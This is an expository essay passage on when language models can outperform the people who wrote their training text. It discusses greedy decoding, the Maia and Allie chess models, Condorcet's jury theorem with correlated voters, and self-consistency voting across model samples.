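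The researchers also tested several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. But they did not compare these answers with those of the people who wrote the training text, so the test does not show that the models outperform those people.

### Maia and Allie

Maia, an earlier family of chess models, showed a similar effect. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, with bands running from the 1100s to the 1900s. Maia plays the move it predicts a person is most likely to make, without searching ahead, which amounts to greedy decoding.

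The 2020 paper measures how often Maia predicts human moves, not how well it plays. Most of the versions it reports were best at predicting players slightly stronger than those they were trained on. For instance, the version trained on players rated in the 1100s was best at predicting players rated in the 1200s. This could mean that the move weak players make most often is one that better players make more consistently. Stronger players may also just be easier to predict.

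Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, say in the Lichess post *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version plays above the level of its training games. They compare the weakest version to a committee of players rated 1100 who average out their individual mistakes. An undated Lichess profile page lists this version at 1582 in slow games, and another copy of the page lists it at 1459 in blitz.

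A more controlled test showed a smaller gain. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, had Maia and several versions of their model, Allie, play 7,483 blitz games against people. Against opponents rated around 1100, Maia, which picks the most likely move, performed at 1251. The version of Allie that sampled moves at temperature 1 and imitated players of its opponents' level performed at 1134, roughly the strength of those players. Maia's higher rating is what the theory predicts, but the two models also differ in design and training data, so the decoding method may not account for the whole difference.

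Allie's results against strong players show a limit of sharpening. When it imitated players rated about 2500, it performed at 2136 with sampling and 2260 with greedy decoding, which is still about 240 points below them. The proofs assume a model that matches its authors exactly, and Allie evidently did not match these players. Strong players calculate ahead, which a network may be unable to reproduce in a single step. A version of Allie that searched through future moves, and searched longer where people would think longer, performed at 2528.

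### When authors share the same error

People often explain these results by comparing a model to a crowd. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a forum post, uses Francis Galton's report of a 1906 competition to guess an ox's weight. The median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The post argues that a model trained on many people's writing can similarly remove their random errors.

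But greedy decoding picks the most common answer, not the median. If a bridge was built in 1932, and half the authors date it to 1930 and half to 1934, the median and the mean are both correct, but greedy decoding returns either 1930 or 1934. For a quantity like weight, the most common guess might be a round number.

A commenter on the post raised a more serious objection, that bias rather than noise could account for most human error. Suppose Dora, Emil and Fay are right as often as before, but always write 1934 when they are wrong. The table shows how often the model then gives the correct year.

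| Decoding | Different errors | Same error |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 83% | 16% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 99% | 2% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

The authors are equally accurate in both columns. In the right-hand column, sharpening turns an error the model makes 60 per cent of the time into one it makes nearly always. Greedy decoding is then less accurate than every author, including Fay, who is right 30 per cent of the time. Someone who sees only the model's answers cannot tell the two cases apart, because at low temperature the model is equally consistent in both.

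Chess players share errors too. Anderson and colleagues describe a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move. The Maia models predict that people stop playing that move at a rating of about 1500, and a committee of weaker players would make the mistake every time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network to predict whether more than 10 per cent of players would blunder in a given common position. It was right 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so some positions clearly mislead many people.

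A Lichess user reports in a blog post that, in most of the positions they tried, Maia models of different levels either all found the right move or all made a mistake. Maia therefore gains strength overall because the scattered errors it removes outweigh the shared errors it makes more consistently. This balance may differ in other subjects.

### Finding the right author

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways for a model to outperform its sources. In denoising, the model removes their scattered errors. In selection, it relies on whoever knows the subject, and in generalisation, it answers a question that none of its sources could. Only denoising depends on the correct answer being the most common one among people who all address the same question.

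They tested all three using about 54,500 facts about 25,000 invented people, places and other things, so that a pretrained model could not have already learned the answers. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs of simple sentences, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss."

In the denoising test, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20 per cent, GPT-2 answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly with greedy decoding. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert, as the formula for the average requires.

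Abreu and colleagues note that in reality non-experts often share misconceptions. Selection can help here, because it drops the assumption that all authors are equally likely to address every question. Suppose an engineer is right about every bridge and wrong about every church, and a historian is the other way round. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 50 per cent. The model's score at temperature 1 depends on who writes about what:

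| Share of each subject's sentences written by its expert | Model's score at temperature 1 | Model's score with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% if it breaks ties at random |
| 10% | 10% | 0% |

In the top row, the model beats both authors without any sharpening, because the question itself changes the weight on each author. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two authors *a* and *b*, a model without sharpening can beat both only if:

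$$E\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

Here *r* is an author's reward on a question, *g* is the probability that the author is the one who addresses it, and E is the average over test questions. On the whole, the author who writes more about a question must be the one who answers it better, but this is not sufficient. If the engineer were right about everything and wrote 90 per cent of the sentences on each subject, the condition would hold, but the model would score only 95 per cent (90 on bridges and 100 on churches), while she would score 100.

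Cunningham (2023) made a similar argument earlier, in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. He thinks language models work well because people tend to write about what they know, so a model answers a question about water as a hydrologist would. By the same logic, it gives an astrologer's answer to a question about astrology. He expects models to do badly on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write most may know least.

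In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 fields and varied how closely experts kept to the fields they knew. An expert who knew a share *s* of a field wrote down each of its facts with probability *αs* + 1 − *α*. An expert who knew 1 per cent of a field would therefore write down about 1 per cent of its facts at *α* = 1 and about 21 per cent at *α* = 0.8.

Accuracy rose with *α* and was nearly perfect with enough experts, even when each knew only 1 per cent of the facts. But the program again seems to have drawn each expert's errors independently, so denoising probably contributed to these scores. A stricter test of selection would give all the non-experts the same false beliefs.

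### Answers that no author knew

Selection cannot produce the right answer to a question that every author would get wrong. In the generalisation experiment, each expert knew a single field, and the questions required two facts from different fields, such as which award a film's screenwriter had won. One expert might know who wrote the film and another which award that person won, but no expert knew both.

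Abreu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the separate facts and on up to 80,000 examples of joined facts that a single expert knew. It learned nearly all the separate facts. With all 80,000 examples, it answered 34 per cent of the questions that crossed fields correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a guessing rule based on which answers were common. Rewording the separate facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37 per cent.

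They argue that training should favour joining facts once this is simpler than memorising the examples. Joining needs a table of at most 54,500 single facts, plus some fixed amount for the joining step, while memorising all the examples needs 80,000 entries. Joining could therefore easily be the simpler solution, yet the model answered only about a third of the questions correctly. This result gives some reason to doubt their assumption that training finds the simplest solution.

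The model's accuracy rose to over 60 per cent when it named the screenwriter before giving the award. Abreu and colleagues point out that answering in steps turns generalisation back into selection, because at least one expert knows the answer to each step.

Cunningham also describes how a model might find a pattern that the people who wrote its training text had missed. Suppose the corpus contained many records of where Venus had appeared in the sky, but no astronomer had noticed the regularity in them. If the model were asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it would repeat astronomers' mistaken prediction. If it were instead given the start of an observation record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it might continue with the correct position. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people in this way.

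## Condorcet's jury theorem and why corpus prediction does not meet its conditions

When every answer has a single wording, greedy decoding gives the one that most authors wrote. People might trust that answer for the same reason they trust a majority vote. The mathematical case for majorities dates to 1785, when the French philosopher and mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem.

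### The theorem

An odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Whichever option that is, each voter picks it with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. Given the truth, the voters' choices are independent of each other. The option with more votes wins, so the probability that the majority is right is:

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

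Condorcet concluded that this probability rises toward 1 as *n* grows. For example, if *p* is 0.6 and there are three voters, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. In a very large group, about 60 per cent of the votes will be right, so the majority will almost always be right.

Suppose the voters are authors who each write one date for the bridge, and a model reproduces each date's share in their text. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the share of correct dates in the corpus, which is how far that share typically is from 60 per cent.

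| Authors | Majority is right | Sampled answer is right | Typical error in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 49 points |
| 3 | 64.8% | 60% | 28 points |
| 5 | 68.3% | 60% | 22 points |
| 101 | 98% | 60% | 5 points |
| 1,001 | practically 100% | 60% | 1.5 points |

Adding authors makes the majority more reliable. It also lets the model estimate more precisely how often such authors are right, but if they are right 60 per cent of the time, a model that samples its answers in that proportion is still wrong 40 per cent of the time.

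### Shares and verdicts

A jury's votes are evidence about what is true, while a model's training text is evidence about what the next author will write. The same split can therefore justify very different probabilities. Under the theorem's premises, and if both options are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a majority is right depends only on the number of votes by which it wins. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula for a margin of *d* votes:

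$$P(\text{majority is right}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

Opposing votes cancel, and each of the *d* remaining votes multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1.5 when *p* is 0.6.

| Split between 1932 and 1934 | Probability of 1932 in a model that matches the shares | Probability that 1932 is right under the theorem's premises |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 0.60 | 69% |
| 60 to 40 | 0.60 | 99.97% |
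| 510 to 490 | 0.51 | 99.97% |

If the 100 authors met the theorem's premises, a reader of their sentences should be almost certain of 1932. But training would heavily penalise a model that gave 1932 a probability of 0.9997, because 40 of the authors wrote 1934.

The last row also shows that the formula is unreliable when its premises are false. If 1,000 authors were each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of each other, a split as close as 510 to 490 would almost never happen. Such a split is therefore a reason to doubt the premises before trusting the 99.97 per cent figure.

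Greedy decoding turns the shares into a single answer by returning the option with the most votes. With 101 authors who met the premises, that answer would be right 98 per cent of the time. The chess model that outplayed its sources gained from this kind of vote counting. However, greedy decoding only counts the votes, and the theorem's guarantee also depends on who votes and how they vote.

### A common question, two options and one vote each

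*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the premises of the original theorem. Voters are equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, and each picks one of two options. The theorem also assumes that everyone is answering the same question and that the question has a correct answer.

Authors in a corpus may be answering different questions. Suppose the bridge opened to traffic in 1932 and the mayor held the official ceremony in 1934. Authors who give 1932 and authors who give 1934 could then both be right, and the majority would only show which event people prefer to write about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the similar example of a presidential election, where some voters may ask who would best promote the public good and others who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Much of a corpus also consists of stories, jokes and expressions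 of taste, which may have no correct continuation.

The restriction to two options matters less, because in 2001 List and Goodin proved a version of the theorem for any finite number of options, in which the option with the most votes wins. The correct option has to be more likely than each wrong one, but its probability can be below one half. If each author gives the correct year with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong years with probability 0.1, the correct year will almost certainly get the most votes in a large enough group. Greedy decoding can remove scattered errors under the same condition.

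Turning such a question into a choice between two options can make it harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a panel of competent climate scientists who must decide whether global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even if that is the correct figure, the evidence may fit nearby figures just as well, so most members may vote "no".

Authors do not have one vote each, either. Suppose 99 authors write one sentence each about the bridge and another author writes 100, all giving the same answer. That author alone decides the majority, so the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. People who write nothing have no vote, and because of reporting bias, those who do write are not a random sample.

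### Competence above one half

When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three voters is right 35 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 voters only 2 per cent. The popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA are cases of this kind, and a larger corpus written by people who believed them would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

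Adding more authors does not always make the majority reliable, even if authors are right more than half the time on average. Suppose authors are right 90 per cent of the time about two thirds of all bridges and always wrong about the rest. They are right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority will be wrong about the remaining third of the bridges however many authors there are.

Differences between authors cause another problem. A historian who is right 90 per cent of the time does worse as part of a jury with two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The jury is right if she is right and at least one of them agrees, or if she is wrong and both outvote her:

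$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.4^2) + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 = 0.792$$

If 100 such people were added instead of two, and everyone judged independently, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. A large group can therefore make up for its less accurate members, but a small one may not, and many facts appear in the writing of only a few authors.

### Authors who share a source

Independence is the least realistic premise for a corpus. Suppose 101 authors take the opening date from the same newspaper without checking it, and the newspaper is right 60 per cent of the time. They all write the same year, so their majority is right no more often than a single author would be.

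Partial copying can be nearly as harmful. In a model from the 1980s by Boland and colleagues, each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise decides independently. The next table applies this model to the newspaper, assuming that authors who don't copy are also right 60 per cent of the time.

| Chance that an author copies | 101 authors: majority is right | Unlimited authors: majority is right |
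|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% | 100% |
| 25% | 66% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

The right-hand column changes abruptly when authors copy one time in six. Below that level, more than half of all authors write the correct date even when the newspaper is wrong, so the majority in a large crowd is still correct. Above it, fewer than half do, and the majority in a large crowd repeats the newspaper's mistake. A model that samples its answers is right 60 per cent of the time in every row, because copying does not change how often a typical author is right.

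Copying does change what the model learns from a particular corpus. If half the authors copy the newspaper, about 80 per cent of all authors write the correct year when the newspaper is right, and only 30 per cent do when it is wrong. As the corpus grows, the share approaches one of these two figures, not 60 per cent.

Authors who have never met or read each other's work can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that shared evidence, language and methods make votes depend on each other, even in a secret ballot. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the only record of a bridge's date is a town register that gives the wrong year for one bridge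 in twenty, a million careful historians cannot be right more than 95 per cent of the time.

### Versions that tolerate shared errors

Defenders of majority voting have long known that real voters are not independent, and they have proved theorems with weaker assumptions. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2017) shows that large groups can still converge on the right answer if the average covariance between voters approaches zero as the group grows. Covariance measures how strongly one voter's being right is associated with another's being right. The result covers plurality votes and averages as well as majority votes, and it allows average competence to fall as the group grows, as long as it does not fall too quickly.

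Suppose the authors in a corpus are evenly divided among *m* independent newspapers and copy the dates they find there. Two authors picked at random share a newspaper with probability 1/*m*, so the average covariance is 0.6 × 0.4/*m*, which approaches zero only if the number of newspapers keeps growing. With 11 newspapers, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time, whether the corpus has 110 authors or 11 million. With 101 newspapers, it is right 98 per cent of the time.

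A larger corpus therefore has to bring in new sources, not just more people repeating the old ones. Removing duplicate documents would help with word-for-word copies, but not with a hundred articles that reword the same press release. Pivato also shows that discussion among voters does no harm in the limit if no individual has too much influence. A corpus in which most authors look up dates in the same encyclopedia would not meet this condition.

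Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, changed both main premises. They require votes to be independent only given the circumstances that affect everyone, such as the available evidence. Some of those circumstances will be misleading, and voters are then more likely to be wrong than right, so they require only a tendency to competence. This means that, for any amount, a voter's chance of being right must exceed one half by that amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount.

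For example, suppose each author is right with probability 0.8 about the 70 per cent of bridges where the evidence is clear, and with probability 0.2 about the other 30 per cent, where it is misleading.

| Authors | Majority right, clear evidence | Majority right, misleading evidence | Majority right, all bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 68% |
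| 101 | practically 100% | practically 0% | 70% |

Larger groups do better here, but they cannot exceed 70 per cent. On the bridges with misleading evidence, they do much worse than a single author.

This theorem is the best argument for greedy decoding, because it explains why the most common answer could be better than a sampled one even when authors share errors. It still assumes that authors judge the shared evidence independently and don't copy each other's conclusions. It also assumes that, among the questions people ask, clear evidence is at least as common as equally misleading evidence. This last condition may hold for everyday facts, but it is false for TruthfulQA, and users can't tell from an answer which kind of question they have asked.

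### Averaging estimates of a quantity

Another result about the wisdom of crowds concerns quantities. Suppose five authors estimate how many people attended the bridge's opening, and write 900, 1,000, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,600. The mean is 1,200, a number that no author wrote. If 1,200 people attended, the mean is exactly right, although the authors are off by 280 on average.

A model that matches frequencies would give 1,000 a probability of 0.4, each of the other three numbers 0.2, and 1,200 zero. A sampled answer would therefore be off by 280 on average, just like a typical author. Greedy decoding would return 1,000. Averaging many sampled answers would give a result close to 1,200, but the averaging would happen outside the model. A trained model might still give 1,200 some probability because it resembles the other numbers.

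The mean of many estimates approaches the true value if the estimates are independent, come from the same distribution and are correct on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the last condition as essential but suspect. If all the authors had seen the same inflated figure in a newspaper, their errors would not cancel. Averaging is also unsuitable for the opening date. If the correct year is 1932, and sixty authors write 1932 while forty write 1934, the mean is 1932.8, which is less accurate than the majority's answer.

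### Many samples from one model

Software can also hold a vote among a model's own answers by sampling several chains of thought for the same question and returning the most common final answer, a method called self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent.

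If someone draws 101 dates from the 60/40 bridge model, 1932 will win the vote about 98 per cent of the time, as in the theorem. The samples are independent, because the software draws each one afresh. But 0.6 is the probability that the model writes 1932, not the probability that a witness is right. If the bridge opened in 1934, the vote will be wrong 98 per cent of the time. Drawing more samples gives a more accurate estimate of the model's distribution but no new evidence about the bridge. With 25 samples, the estimate of the 60 per cent share is typically off by 10 percentage points, and with 2,500 samples by one point.

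Bay and Yearick (*When More Sampling Hurts*, 2026) prove that a vote among a model's sampled answers approaches the model's most common answer as the number of samples grows. The vote's accuracy on a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. They measure this limit with published samples from three post-trained models.

| Model and questions | One sample is right | Vote is right | At least one sample is right |
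|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

MATH-500 is a set of harder, competition-style problems, and the data contained 256 samples for each problem. The vote had stopped improving much by about 64 samples because the most common answer was wrong for 55 per cent of problems. Dependence between samples did not limit the vote, since a problem's chance of success barely varied between separate runs.

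Scattered errors explain much of the improvement on MATH-500. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time for only 20 per cent of the problems, yet the vote was right for 45 per cent. On the other problems the vote got right, the model was wrong at least half the time, but its wrong answers were so varied that the correct answer was still the most common, as List and Goodin's condition requires.

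Adding samples to a majority vote can lower accuracy when a test mixes easy and hard questions, contrary to another claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, that accuracy always improves with more samples, though by less and less. Suppose a model gives the correct one of two answers with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half. A single sample is right 67.5 per cent of the time on average. A vote among five is right 70 per cent of the time, but a vote among 101 is right only 58 per cent of the time, because larger votes are wrong more often on the hard questions. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports this pattern in practice.

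Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on many questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small post-trained models for each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama. The Qwen result is more informative because Llama's accuracy was close to chance for four-option questions.

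*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of giving more weight to answers in which the model is more confident, on eight models and five sets of questions. None reliably beat a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations.

### Consensus without an answer key

Most evidence for self-consistency comes from mathematics. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting also helps with questions whose answers are harder to check. They used five post-trained models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters and four sets of yes/no questions: 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 common-sense questions from Com2Sense, and 100 about events after the models' training data ended.

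They sampled 25 answers per question from each model at each of two temperatures. The table compares the average accuracy of a single answer with that of the majority answer at temperature 1.

| Model | HLE: single / majority | BoolQ: single / majority | Forecasts: single / majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27% / 29% | 61% / 61% | 53% / 54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10% / 12% | 74% / 80% | 50% / 49% |
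| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% / 9% | 80% / 80% | 49% / 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28% / 25% | 75% / 77% | 50% / 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% / 20% | 70% / 70% | 52% / 52% |

Voting made little difference on any of these sets. The forecasts were no better than coin tosses, so there was no knowledge for a vote to combine. On HLE, the models did much worse than coin tosses, partly because HLE's creators had filtered out questions that leading models of the time could answer, which left questions with tempting wrong answers. With only 35 to 100 questions per set, the study could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points.

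On Com2Sense, voting appeared to lower the accuracy of three models by more than 20 points. Drops that large would require many close votes, but the majority answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5 per cent of cases. The drops may therefore reflect a scoring problem, and the argument against voting is stronger without them.

Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ from one another, while a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. This explains the gains from voting on GSM8K and MATH-500 better than the argument by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that voting works in mathematics because software can check the answers, since the vote on those benchmarks used no checker to pick its answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also describe yes/no questions as the most favourable case for polling, but List and Goodin's version of the theorem suggests the opposite, because with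 two options the correct one needs more than half of the votes to win.

They also tested a rule that Prelec and colleagues designed for cases where the majority is wrong. It asks people to answer a question and predict how others will answer, then picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The 80 per cent who wrongly say yes expect 95 per cent to agree, and the 20 per cent who correctly say no expect 80 per cent to say yes. On average, people predict that 8 per cent will say no. Because 20 per cent actually do, the rule correctly picks "no".

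The rule was not consistently more accurate than a single answer from the models. On HLE, the opposite of its choice was right 80 per cent of the time. The rule would also be difficult to apply to a corpus, because authors seldom state how many people they expect to disagree with them.

Polling several models instead of one could bring in independent judgments, but models also share errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of 32 characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. The choices of some pairs of models had correlations of up to 0.35, although no answer was correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. Weaker voters can outvote a strong one even when their errors are unrelated, as in the case of the historian,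 so the stronger evidence of shared errors is that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much such dependence costs. For *n* voters whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent voters who would give an equally precise estimate is:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

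The nine models in that study evaluated other models' answers, and their errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. Their nine votes were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.
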